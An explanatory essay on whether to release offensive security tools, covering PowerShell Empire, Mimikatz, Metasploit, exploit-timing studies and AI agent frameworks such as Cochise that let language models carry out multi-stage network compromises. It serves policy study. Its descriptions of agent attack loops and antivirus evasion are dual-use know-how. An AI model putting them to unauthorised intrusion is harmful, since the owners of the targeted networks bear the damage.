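# Releasing AI agent frameworks that can be used for hacking: lessons from the dispute over red-team tools

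## Red-team tools, AI agent frameworks and the choices open to their makers

Offensive security tools are programs, published or sold for authorised testing, that perform an attacker's actions. Security teams run them to learn whether an intruder could enter a network and how far the intruder would get. Criminals and states run the same programs in real intrusions, and security professionals have argued for two decades about whether publishing them does more good than harm.

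The dispute over red-team tools now extends to AI, because programmers have written software that lets a language model plan and carry out red-team tests. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, calls such software an agentic offensive framework (AOF) when its purpose is to carry out stages of a cyberattack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents involving AOFs at US federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Security professionals have no settled norm for what developers of AOFs should publish, to whom, when and with what safeguards.

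### Tests, and the tools testers use

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes testers "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might" and compares the test to a health check that finds high blood pressure before it does damage. A penetration test goes further than an automatic scan for weaknesses. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) explains that a tester usually explores the system by hand and exploits a real flaw. A red team is a group of people who imitate a real attacker to test an organisation's defenders. The entry *red team* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, says the purpose is to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work in practice.

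The tools serve different stages of an attack. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a proof of concept is an exploit published to show that the flaw is real. CISA's *Publicly Available Tools Seen in Cyber Incidents Worldwide*, a 2018 alert by the cyber security authorities of five countries, describes, for example, how attackers that summer targeted web servers with a flaw in Adobe ColdFusion, a platform for building web applications. The flaw let outsiders run code on the servers.

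Intruders use credential-theft tools after they have broken in. The best-known one, Mimikatz, extracts the passwords of people logged in to a Windows machine, and the intruder can then use them to reach other machines. A command-and-control (C2) framework lets an operator control compromised machines from a central server. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, notes that attackers commonly disguise the traffic between the server and the machines as normal activity. One such framework, PowerShell Empire, was designed in 2015 for penetration testing. It lets an operator who already has a foothold gain higher privileges, collect passwords and move through the network. CISA found that skilled testers, hostile states, organised criminals and amateurs all used such tools.

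The dispute over publishing red-team tools grew out of an older one over publishing vulnerabilities. Under full disclosure, the person who finds a flaw publishes it openly to force the people responsible to act. Under coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, agrees on time for a patch and publishes afterwards. Happe and colleagues recount that practitioners argued for full disclosure, while vendors preferred coordinated disclosure. The release of Mimikatz applied the reasoning behind full disclosure to a working program. Benjamin Delpy wrote it in 2007 to demonstrate a weakness in how Windows handled credentials and, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Mimikatz*, released it to prove that Microsoft needed to change. But a program of this sort stays useful to attackers long after publication. Newer versions of Windows block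 or restrict many of Mimikatz's functions, yet attackers still used it to spread the NotPetya malware in 2017. By 2019, professionals were disputing the release of PowerShell Empire on much the same lines.

### What an agent framework does

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent framework, also called a scaffold or harness, is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of planning and acting. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's programming agent. The framework sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the framework runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

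Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, applied the same idea to penetration testing with a framework of only 630 lines. Their authorised target was a practice network of five Windows servers, with weaknesses like those of a badly maintained small company. One test runs as follows:

1. A person states the goal: starting from a single Linux machine inside the network, take control of its three domains, which are groups of users and computers under common administration.
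2. The model, in the role of planner, draws up a tree of tasks and selects one.
3. A second instance of the model, the executor, turns that task into a command. The framework sends the command to the Linux machine, which runs it.
4. The output returns to the executor, which corrects a failed command or issues the next one. When the task is finished, or a limit on the number of rounds runs out, it writes a summary.
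5. The framework discards the executor with its short-term memory. The planner reads the summary, revises the tree and picks the next task.

Happe and Cito ran this five times each with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each model took all three domains in three of its five runs. Opus captured about 38 accounts an hour, compared with 16 for Gemini, though the rates varied widely between runs. Opus also cost twelve times as much per hour.

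### Three parts with separate owners

The model, the framework and the attack tools in that test came from different suppliers, and each supplier can release or withhold its part whatever the others do. Google and Anthropic kept their models on their own servers. Happe and Cito put the framework on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The attack tools came with Kali Linux, a version of Linux with common testing programs preinstalled.

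A framework's maker often has little say over which model people run it with. ARTEX, one of the frameworks in CISA's alert, works with any large language model, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026). A user banned by one provider can switch to another or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. PentestGPT, a research framework, is less flexible. Happe and Cito point out that it is built on Anthropic's own coding agent, so it runs only with Anthropic's models. Anthropic can therefore cut off a PentestGPT user, even though the framework is not its own.

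Models also improve after a framework's release. Happe and colleagues say that Cochise's success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. A safeguard that worked against the old model may fail against its successor, and the framework's maker cannot prevent the change.

Users can also add tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software and services. A model with such connections is called a tool-connected model. Bolin cautions that Codex's restrictions on its own command-running tool do not extend to tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. So a developer can leave every attack tool out of a framework and still publish something that a user can turn into an offensive system in an afternoon.

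How much of the danger comes from the model and how much from the framework is disputed. Happe and Cito argue that Cochise's offensive capability comes from the models, which is also part of their case for publishing it. The gap between Opus and Gemini with identical code partly supports this. However, in their pilot runs an even simpler framework, mini-SWE-agent, achieved a first break-in but never a multi-stage compromise. They treat this as an observation about one pairing of model and framework, but it does suggest that Cochise's planner contributed something.

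### The release choices

Makers have options besides fully open and fully closed release, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between the two a false dichotomy. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) places AI systems on a scale with six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. For security tools, two more options need to be added: detection rules and licences limited to vetted users. The table lists the options from most to least open.

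| Choice | What outsiders receive | Who can revoke access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted publication | The complete tool, to copy and change | Nobody; the author can delete only the original |
| Delayed publication | The complete tool, after a wait or in stages | The author can stop stages still to come; nobody can recall the rest |
| Publication with detection rules | The complete tool, with patterns that help security software recognise it | Nobody |
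| Partial release | Some components, such as a framework without its attack modules | Nobody, for the published parts; the author still controls the rest |
| Vetted licence | A working copy, once the supplier has checked who the customer is | The supplier, by ending the licence; it has no hold on a cracked copy, one with the licence check removed |
| Hosted access | Use of the tool on the supplier's servers | The supplier, at any time |
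| No release | Nothing, or a written description | There is no outside access to revoke, barring a leak or theft |

Events in late 2026 support the first row. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the company behind that AI testing tool discontinued it after attackers abused it. Independent forks, which are separate copies of an open-source project that survive if the original disappears, stayed accessible. ARTEX's developer also took that framework down, but Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, interviewed several people who were still distributing it.

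Delay is most useful when someone can make good use of the time. With a single flaw, the vendor can write a patch. An agent framework isn't tied to a particular flaw, so there is no particular vendor to warn, and Happe and colleagues therefore consider coordinated disclosure practically infeasible for it. A staged release can still allow time for study. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and researchers examined possible harms in the meantime. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted version opened, as Solaiman recounts.

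Detection rules work best against careless attackers. When an intruder broke into a British energy company in February 2018, PowerShell Empire's traffic revealed the intrusion because the intruder had kept the tool's default settings. The CISA alert that reports this case also warns that slight changes to Mimikatz's code can get it past antivirus software. For agentic frameworks, the agency advised defenders in 2026 to watch for behaviour, such as high-volume bursts of activity, which is harder to disguise by editing a file.

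Hosted access gives the supplier more control than any other option that lets outsiders use the tool. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this idea, called structured access, as a controlled interface through which a developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access; the paper's own proposal would have regulators administer the tiers of access. The supplier still has to decide whom to cut off. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that searching for vulnerabilities is not in itself misuse, so a supplier has to tell legitimate users from malicious ones who may be making the same requests.

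### Marginal risk

Attackers would have some tools even without a given release. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds compared with not releasing. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for the misuse of open models beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. They concede that marginal risk alone cannot settle whether to release a model, since it leaves out the benefits of releasing it and the downsides of withholding it. The main benefit of releasing a security tool is that defenders can prevent attacks by testing with it.

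The numbers below are invented counts of successful attacks in one year. The second column leaves out any attacks that better testing prevents. The total is marginal risk minus attacks prevented, so a positive total means the release added more attacks than it prevented.

| Invented case | Without the release | With the release | Marginal risk | Attacks prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
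| Many defenders test and repair | 100 | 130 | +30 | 45 | −15 |
| Few defenders act on the results | 100 | 130 | +30 | 15 | +15 |
| A similar free tool already exists | 125 | 130 | +5 | 8 | −3 |
| Users plug in a stronger model | 100 | 170 | +70 | 50 | +20 |

The tool and the attackers are the same in the first two rows, but the result changes sign because defenders are slower in the second. The third row shows that if attackers could have used a rival tool, defenders could have too, so the release does less good as well as less harm. People who defend a release by pointing to existing alternatives tend to overlook this. A real estimate would also have to weigh severity, because one attack on a hospital may matter more than twenty on abandoned websites.

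Nobody observes what would have happened without the release, and researchers seldom try to estimate it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their own framework and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

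In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection, and they knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with one. The incidents that CISA reports suggest that the statement about known cases is out of date, at least for AI-driven attacks in general. But counting these incidents doesn't measure marginal risk, because some of the attackers would have broken in by other means. In CISA's view, the frameworks let attackers work faster and at larger scale but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The added speed and scale do increase the risk, but by an unknown amount.

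Even good measurements can mislead if the baseline is poorly chosen. If, hypothetically, each new framework added three successful attacks a year over the one before it, every release would look negligible beside its predecessor, but twenty releases would add sixty attacks a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends that companies or regulators first set a level of risk they will tolerate, then judge each increment against that level.

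## PowerShell Empire: the 2019 argument over free attack tools

PowerShell is a scripting language that Microsoft includes in Windows so that administrators can automate their work. Empire used it to attack the network being tested, with modules ranging from keystroke recorders to Mimikatz, according to SpecterOps' *Empire (Retired)*. CISA warned in its 2018 alert that traditional antivirus software could have trouble detecting Empire, because PowerShell is a normal part of Windows and Empire could run almost entirely in memory.

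Intruders liked it for the same reasons. CISA reports that in December 2017 the group APT19 targeted a multinational law firm with Word documents that carried Empire's code. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's label for a skilled, patient and usually state-backed group.) MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue entry *Empire* (2019) cites reports of the tool's use by the Russian state groups Turla and Sandworm, the Chinese state group APT40, and FIN12, a ransomware gang that targeted healthcare organisations.

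Empire's developers, several of whom worked at the security firm SpecterOps, stopped maintaining it on 31 July 2019. One of them, Chris Ross, said they had set out to show what intruders could do with PowerShell and to make defenders aware of it, and Cyber Security News quotes him as saying "we feel that we've accomplished that objective". A year earlier, SpecterOps's chief executive had made a stronger claim. In *A Push Toward Transparency*, McGuire (2018) wrote that Empire and the projects that followed it helped Microsoft make informed decisions about new defences, including one that lets antivirus software inspect scripts and another that records the code PowerShell executes. McGuire's firm sells red-team services, and he also credits champions of PowerShell inside Microsoft, so his account doesn't establish how much Empire contributed.

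The code stayed online, and users had forked it more than 1,500 times, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Resurrected PowerShell Empire Framework Converted to Python 3*. BC Security, another security firm, had made one fork for a workshop at the DEF CON hacker conference. The workshop showed students how simple changes could get a well-known framework past some modern defences. Offensive Security, the company behind Kali Linux, then asked BC Security to convert Empire to Python 3, because Kali was dropping the older version of the language. BC Security released the result as Empire 3.0 in December 2019. It had also added a newer Mimikatz and removed some of the features by which Microsoft's antivirus program recognised Empire. *Not Your Grandfather's Empire* (Cx01N, 2024) describes capabilities the firm was still adding five years later.

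### The row over Empire 3.0

BC Security predicted in its announcement that Empire would "remain a major threat vector employed by APTs, malware authors, and Red Teams". Richard Bejtlich, a security strategist who had worked at the incident-response company Mandiant and its parent, FireEye, quoted the line on Twitter and asked, "SO WHY ARE YOU UPDATING IT?"

BC Security said in the announcement that companies were best served by testers who imitate the attacks those companies are most likely to face. This justification differs from Ross's because a demonstration is finished once Microsoft and its customers have responded to it, whereas a tool for imitating current attackers needs updates for as long as attackers keep changing. But attackers could use the updates too, and testers didn't need them to imitate an intruder who relied on the July code, since they could already run that code themselves.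 BC Security pointed out that published reports cover only the attackers who got caught, so nobody knows what the rest are using. That's true, but it also means that nobody could check whether the new evasion features resembled anything real attackers were doing.

In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich argued more broadly that defenders had spent a decade trying to make intrusions more expensive while penetration testers were doing the intruders' research and development for them. He added that shared tools make it harder to tell who is behind an attack and pass techniques from a few elite groups to every criminal with an internet connection. Ranum (2000) had already objected that engineers at security companies spent their free time writing the attack tools that their employers sold products to stop.

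Andrew Thompson, who also worked at FireEye and Mandiant, had made the most contested argument in an essay on misconceptions about the unrestricted release of offensive security tools. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, a sympathetic blogger, daniel-infosec, summarises the essay as arguing that unrestricted release does more harm than good. Thompson did not object to writing the tools. In a tweet that Miessler reproduces, he said they serve security but that releasing them on the public internet "is not the best way to do it". He described a threat as a combination of motive, opportunity and capability, where a newly found vulnerability is an opportunity and a program that automates its use is a capability.

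*Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a December 2019 reply on the Nexus Decode blog, disputed those definitions. The blogger argued that understanding a vulnerability is already a capability, and that the opportunity is the insecure machine, which its owner can fix. Free tools help owners find such machines. This makes the disagreement more useful, since both men accept that a tool makes its user more capable. They disagree about how many owners will test their machines and fix what they find.

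Amit Serper, a security researcher, answered Bejtlich that the red team exists to improve the blue team, the defenders. Daniel Miessler, a security writer, had been about to make a similar point, that red teams use offensive tools to persuade blue teams to take a threat seriously. But a tester can show a client an attack without publishing the tool. Michael Yip made this objection on Twitter when he asked whether people couldn't innovate without sharing with the adversary. His post is collected in the Brakeing Down Security podcast's notes to *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020). Publication matters more when a software vendor has to act. Another participant quoted in the notes accepted that limited release is sometimes right but said that vendors had repeatedly failed to change anything until somebody published.

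Miessler ended up leaning heavily towards more tools wherever an organisation, a city or a country could learn from them. He was willing to discuss controls where learning was impossible, either because the tools were too good or because the victims had nobody to do the learning. He took the second possibility seriously, reproducing a tweet that cites a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, 35% of which had no cybersecurity staff.

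### Six claims

scriptjunkie (2019), in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, tried to bring some order to the quarrel with an outline of arguments for and against four policies: leaving the decision to authors, a voluntary professional norm, government controls, and compulsory sharing. Many of the same arguments recur under several policies. Six claims do most of the work, and they don't stand or fall together.

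**Attackers would build the tools anyway.** Serper predicted that without Empire, state-backed groups would create something defenders had never seen. daniel-infosec grants that even criminals would write their own tools, but notes that this would take money and time they could otherwise spend on something else. So even if the claim is true, releasing a tool can still help attackers by saving them that money and time.

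The argument that attackers "would build it anyway" also fits some attackers better than others. daniel-infosec distinguishes state-backed groups from financially motivated criminals by their motives, but notes that their skills and even their personnel can overlap. A well-funded state group can probably build a substitute for Empire, so the free version mainly gives it deniability and a tool it can discard after exposure with little loss. A small gang may gain an ability it couldn't have afforded. Bejtlich notes that elite groups are few and don't target everyone. The bigger worry for an ordinary business is therefore the gangs, for whom the argument is least convincing.

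**Releasing a tool changes how hard it is to carry out an attack.** Bejtlich says release makes attacks easier. McGuire says PowerShell became less attractive to attackers as its techniques became well known and more organisations switched on Microsoft's defences. They can both be right if attacks are easier just after release and harder once defenders catch up. How long that takes depends on the defender. One participant in the Twitter argument, whose organisation had a dozen full-time detection staff, said even they were struggling to keep up. Empire 3.0 also shows that an update can make attacks easier again.

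**Shared tools hinder attribution.** Finding a program on a machine points to a particular group if only that group uses it, but is little help if anyone can download it. The Nexus Decode blogger conceded this point and replied that investigators would have to rely on other clues. Bejtlich considers the loss serious because governments need attribution for indictments and diplomatic action. Attribution matters less to a company whose immediate problem is getting its files back.

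**Shared tools are easier to detect.** The hacker known as IppSec asked what chance defenders had against private tools if they couldn't detect open-source ones. This is a fair question about defenders' skill, but it leaves out the number of attackers. A public tool may be easier to catch and still do more damage if fifty times as many people use it. Detection also requires people to do it, and daniel-infosec doubts that even a quarter of organisations can respond quickly to new threats, and calls for a survey to find out. CISA adds that each user can configure Empire differently, so ease of detection varies. Skilled groups kept choosing public tools, which suggests that for them the savings outweighed the added risk of getting caught.

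**Restraint by one author changes nothing if others publish.** scriptjunkie argues that a voluntary norm would have no effect because most people who release code already believe in sharing, and cites pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool with restricted sales, as evidence that restrictions fail anyway. Bejtlich himself saw no point in asking testers to keep their work private. But a norm is meant to change what people believe they should do, so their present beliefs can't show that it would fail. Empire's history is mixed evidence. The tool survived after its authors stopped working on it, which supports scriptjunkie. But although Empire had more than 1,500 forks, Kali's makers turned to one team, BC Security, for the conversion that kept it in their distribution. People willing to maintain the tool may have been much scarcer than copies of it, so a refusal from BC Security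 might have made some difference.

**Newcomers need free tools to learn.** scriptjunkie makes this argument on behalf of people without money or connections, who can study published code and then show employers what they have written. daniel-infosec agrees that restrictions would keep some people out but doesn't think this is bad, an opinion he calls probably his most controversial. Medicine and law also restrict entry, and clients benefit. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is partly a question of fairness, which measurement can't settle. But the need to learn doesn't justify every release, because a student can learn how Empire works from an old version on a practice network, without the latest ways to evade antivirus software.

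The other five claims are almost entirely empirical, and there was little data to test them. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, wrote that very little evidence supported either camp, and then presented his own map of which attackers used which tools. The comparisons below would help test the claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would help decide it |
|---|---|
| Attackers would build it anyway | How many groups acquired an equivalent, and how soon, when researchers described a technique but released no tool |
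| Release changes the cost of attacks | Attackers' development time and black-market prices before and after a release, alongside what defenders spent |
| Shared tools hinder attribution | How often investigators identified the culprit in comparable cases with public and private tools |
| Shared tools are easier to detect | Time to detection for each kind of tool, with small organisations in the sample and some estimate of the intrusions that nobody noticed |
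| Restraint changes nothing | Whether attackers moved to an equally good substitute after a maintainer stopped |
| Newcomers need free tools | Skills and jobs of students who trained on older or restricted versions, compared with those who had the newest |

### Proposed compromises

Bejtlich asked only that researchers publish detection and mitigation advice with each new tool. McGuire had already said in 2018 that SpecterOps included immediate defensive steps with its offensive research, so the two were close on this point. Such advice is most useful to organisations that have someone to act on it, and those in the Gartner figure do not.

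Delaying releases had less support. McGuire wrote that SpecterOps often released its work as soon as it was finished and didn't hold it back to gain an edge in its own assessments, though it made an exception for vulnerabilities that a vendor needed time to fix. In January 2021, BC Security began giving Kali users and paying sponsors new versions of Empire 30 days before everyone else, but it did so to fund development. Attackers could avoid the wait by installing Kali, which is free.

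In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) preferred to decide case by case whether to release a tool, and listed questions for an author to ask first. Could an attacker of average skill work out the method without the tool? Is there a patch, and have users had a reasonable time to install it? Could users find out whether they are exposed if nobody released a tool? He counts only consequences, not good intentions, and admits that consequences are hard to judge. He had once published the mistakes in a piece of ransomware's encryption, which could help victims recover their files but also showed the criminals what to fix. Years later he still wasn't sure he had done the right thing. His questions suit a tool built around one flaw better than Empire, which mostly exploited the ordinary workings of PowerShell, a language for administrators.

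Other proposals would restrict who gets the tool or how much of it they get. daniel-infosec suggested a system like the one for medicines, with some tools available to everyone and others only to people who had shown the technical and ethical capacity to use them. The Nexus Decode blogger, who opposed restrictions, described a milder practice in CCDC, a student cyber defence competition, where the volunteers who play the attackers keep their tools private and release snippets over time to help defenders.

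Deliberately incomplete code protects people only as long as finishing it takes skill. Patrick Fussell, IBM's head of adversary simulation, argues in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that this protection is weakening. Six years earlier, he writes, a less experienced attacker who read about a technique still had to set up a lab and debug failures, which gave defenders time. Now a language model can do much of that work. Fussell has long thought that sharing among professionals usually does more good than harm, but he expects the most advanced work to move into vetted private groups, and he already sees conference speakers describing techniques without releasing the full code. He accepts that newcomers will find it harder to get in.

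## Metasploit and Mimikatz: what defenders gained from public tools

People who publish attack tools claim two benefits for defenders. The first is that a tool can pressure a vendor into fixing its product, which protects every customer who receives the fix. Mimikatz is the best-known case. The second is that an organisation can use a tool to find weaknesses in its own network, which protects only that organisation. Metasploit, a free library of exploits, is the best-known tool for this.

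### Mimikatz and the changes to Windows

Someone who signs in to Windows in the morning can open shared folders all day without retyping the password. To allow this, a part of Windows called the Local Security Authority keeps passwords, or secrets derived from them, in memory. Mimikatz showed that another program could read them. When Mulder (2016) ran it on a fully updated Windows 7 machine, it returned the user's password in readable form. Mulder found it effectively useless, though, for anyone without administrator rights.

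An intruder needs administrator rights to exploit this weakness, and those rights already give control of the machine. The weakness still matters because the passwords in memory may belong to other people. If a network administrator has signed in to a receptionist's computer to repair it, an intruder on that computer may gain access to the whole network.

According to CIO's *What is Mimikatz?*, Microsoft dismissed the flaw when Benjamin Delpy reported it in 2011, and he responded by creating the tool and putting it online. In his conference slides *mimikatz 2.0*, Delpy (2014) dates the tool to 2007 and says he wrote it for his own needs. Microsoft's response therefore probably explains why he published the tool better than why he wrote it. Delpy also asked his audience whether they had ever tried to demonstrate "theoretical" risks and get a reaction, or a budget.

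Microsoft's changes came in stages over the next eleven years.

| Year | What Microsoft changed | Who remained exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Windows 8.1 could keep readable passwords out of memory and offered a protected mode for the LSA | Users of older versions, and anyone who left the protected mode off |
| 2014 | An update offered the password change to Windows 7 | Anyone who installed the update but didn't change a further setting |
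| 2015–2016 | Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016 introduced Credential Guard | Anyone who didn't switch it on |
| 2022 | Windows 11 version 22H2 made both protections the default | Users of older versions, and of machines that don't qualify |

CIO says Windows stopped keeping readable passwords in memory by default only with Windows 10, but Mulder already found none on Windows 8.1. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that on Windows 7, passwords stayed in memory even after the update was installed, until an administrator also changed a setting.

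Removing readable passwords didn't solve the whole problem, because an intruder can sometimes use a hash, a scrambled form of the password, in its place. Microsoft's *Configuring Additional LSA Protection* explains that the protected mode stops unprotected programs from reading the LSA's memory or inserting code into it. Credential Guard, which NVISO's *Windows Credential Guard & Mimikatz* (2018) describes as a response to this kind of theft, uses virtual machine technology to keep the secrets in an isolated process, to which the ordinary LSA has to send requests. Microsoft's *How Credential Guard works* explains that this process runs no device drivers and only a small set of signed Windows files, which gives an intruder less to attack. Among other gaps, Credential Guard doesn't protect local accounts or the central database of accounts on a company's servers.

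Credential Guard also stops saved passwords for remote desktop connections from working and causes programs that extract Windows credentials to fail, according to Microsoft's *Considerations and known issues when using Credential Guard*. Problems like these may help explain why Microsoft took so long to make it the default. Poulsen (2022), announcing a Microsoft question-and-answer event, lists both Credential Guard and LSA protection as defaults in Windows 11 version 22H2.

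Attackers used Mimikatz throughout this period, including in the NotPetya attack four years after Windows 8.1. Vectra AI's *Mimikatz explained* reports, citing MITRE's catalogue, that more than 50 state-backed or similarly persistent groups use it. That count is evidence of the tool's popularity, but it does not show how much risk its public release added.

### Would a private report have been enough?

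If CIO's account is right, Delpy tried a private report and it failed. From this case, scriptjunkie concludes that effective defences against whole classes of attack tend to appear only after people share new techniques and working code. In scriptjunkie's account, Mimikatz led to the protected mode and then to Credential Guard.

The order of events fits, but Microsoft may have been reacting to intrusions as much as to Delpy's demonstration. If so, the release worked partly because criminals used the tool on Microsoft's customers, and those customers' losses have to count against the benefit. A researcher in Delpy's position also had options between a private email and a public download, such as showing the attack on stage without handing out the program, or giving copies to a few of Microsoft's largest customers so that they would complain to Microsoft, though nobody knows whether either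 would have worked in 2011.

The case for publishing the first version is also stronger than the case for updating it. Mimikatz depends on how Windows arranges data in memory, and SpecterOps' *Catching Credential Guard Off Guard* (2025) notes that this arrangement changes between versions, so the tool needs frequent updates. Without them, it would have gradually stopped working on new versions of Windows, although old copies would still have worked on old machines. By 2013 Microsoft had clearly recognized the problem. Delpy's later versions may have helped push it to develop Credential Guard, but they also kept the tool useful to intruders. SpecterOps still calls Mimikatz the go-to tool for this kind of theft, but adds that modern security software raises an alert when someone tries it.

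Publication probably sped up Microsoft's first changes. It's much harder to credit it with the 2022 defaults, because Microsoft had many other reasons to harden Windows by then.

### Metasploit and testing one's own systems

H. D. Moore, an American security researcher, released Metasploit in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 has owned it since 2009. The free version is a collection of modules, many of which exploit one particular flaw each. The modules share an interface, so a tester who has learned to run one can run most of the others without writing any code.

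Suppose a hospital's vulnerability scanner reports that a server has a dangerous flaw. Scanners often infer this from a version number, but the vendor may have repaired the flaw without changing the number, or a firewall may block the attack. To find out, the hospital can run the matching exploit against the server at an agreed time, preferably on a copy, since a failed exploit may crash the machine. If the exploit works, the flaw is real, and the security team has evidence to show the manager who controls the budget. After the repair, the team runs the exploit again to see whether it still works. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) list this check among the uses of proofs of concept, along with helping developers find the faulty part of a program.

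Defenders learn less from a failed exploit than from a successful one. The exploit may have failed because it is unreliable or because the server has an unusual configuration, and a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

Testers could collect exploit code from around the internet instead of using Metasploit, but some of it doesn't work, and criminals have planted malware in fake exploits to infect people who download them. Metasploit's maintained library spares both testers and attackers much of this trouble.

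Published exploits also help an organisation decide what to fix first. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers had therefore exploited 20% of the vulnerabilities with public code and about 2.6% of those without it. A security team with limited time would do well to start with the vulnerabilities that have public code, but it would need to fix others too, because nearly two-thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities had no known public code.

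### Exploit code and the timing of attacks

Few vulnerabilities get public exploit code, but those that do usually get it early. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) searched two public exploit collections for 75,807 vulnerabilities in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*. Over six years, 3,164 had public exploits, and about 4.1% of all the vulnerabilities had one within a year. The median time to publication was two days, though a minority of very late exploits raised the mean to 91 days. The study measured publication, not attacks, so it can't show whether the code did harm.

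*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020), a report by the research firm Cyentia Institute, also tried to measure the attacks. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the report. The data came from Kenna and the network-security company Fortinet. The report tracked the 473 vulnerabilities published in 2019 that attackers were known to have exploited, following them until the middle of 2020. Organisations typically needed about a month after a patch to fix half of their affected machines, and about five months to fix 80%. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks spread an average of 47 days earlier than when the patch came first. For those flaws, attackers stayed ahead of repairs for 12 of the 15 months studied, compared with about 9 months across all the flaws.

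Cyentia's analysts saw three possible explanations: early code might prompt faster repairs, reveal attacks already under way, or help attackers. They tested these in Volume 7 with repair data from nearly 500 organisations. Repairs were slightly slower when the code came first, averaging 63 days instead of 53. Detection rules also tended to appear later, and the analysts suspected this was because early publication disrupted coordination between researchers and vendors. The gap in the timing of attacks had grown from 47 to 98 days. Neither figure is a fixed effect, since the two curves keep diverging and a longer study would find a larger gap.

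This is fairly good evidence against publishing exploit code before a patch exists, though there is one other possible explanation. Sometimes a vendor learns of a flaw because attackers are already using it, and researchers publish code while the vendor is still writing the patch. Attacks on such a flaw come early whether or not researchers publish code.

Kenna Security went further and suggested that publishing exploit code at all helps attackers more than defenders. Exploited flaws with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publication, because serious flaws attract both exploits and attacks. If a flaw is easy to exploit and the affected product is widely used, researchers will want to write about it and criminals will want to use it.

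The invented figures below show how large the distortion could be. In this example, attackers target each easy flaw 100 times and each hard flaw once, whether or not code is public, so publication has no effect on attacks.

| Invented flaws | Attacks on each | Number with public code | Number without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to exploit | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Hard to exploit | 1 | 80 | 820 |
| Average attacks per flaw | | 50.5 | 3.4 |

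Flaws with public code still draw 15 times as many attacks on average, simply because researchers wrote code for most of the easy ones. The real ratio may well include some harm from publication, but the comparison can't separate that harm from the effect of researchers choosing easy flaws.

Cyentia tried a fairer comparison, restricted to flaws that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, and the ratio rose to nearly 30. But these flaws still differ in how easy they are to exploit and how many people run the affected product. Adjusting for official severity scores wouldn't help much, because the scores seem to capture little of what makes a flaw attractive to researchers and criminals. Householder and colleagues found that a higher score only slightly raised the chance of public exploit code, and Cyentia found that the timing of attacks barely changed with the score.

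Counting attacks also has problems. Cyentia's sensors recorded attempts, including those against organisations that didn't run the vulnerable product. Public code may also make it easier for security companies to write detection rules, in which case the sensors would miss more of the attacks on flaws without public code. A more convincing study would compare similar flaws in the same product, patched on the same day, where researchers published code for only some of them.

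### Newer data

Attackers have become faster since Cyentia's studies. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which attackers were exploiting a vulnerability 22 minutes after disclosure. If that becomes common, publishing exploit code on the day of the patch will be nearly as bad for most organisations as publishing it the day before, because almost nobody patches that fast.

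It remains unclear whether public tools lead to attacks. runZero's *KEVology* (2026) finds that exploits often reach widely available tools days, weeks or even years before CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that the tools led to the attacks, because the date of a catalogue entry isn't the date of the first attack. *Bits and Pieces* (Yoshioka, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2025), a study of internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers, finds that neither severity scores nor public proofs of concept fully explained which flaws attackers chose.

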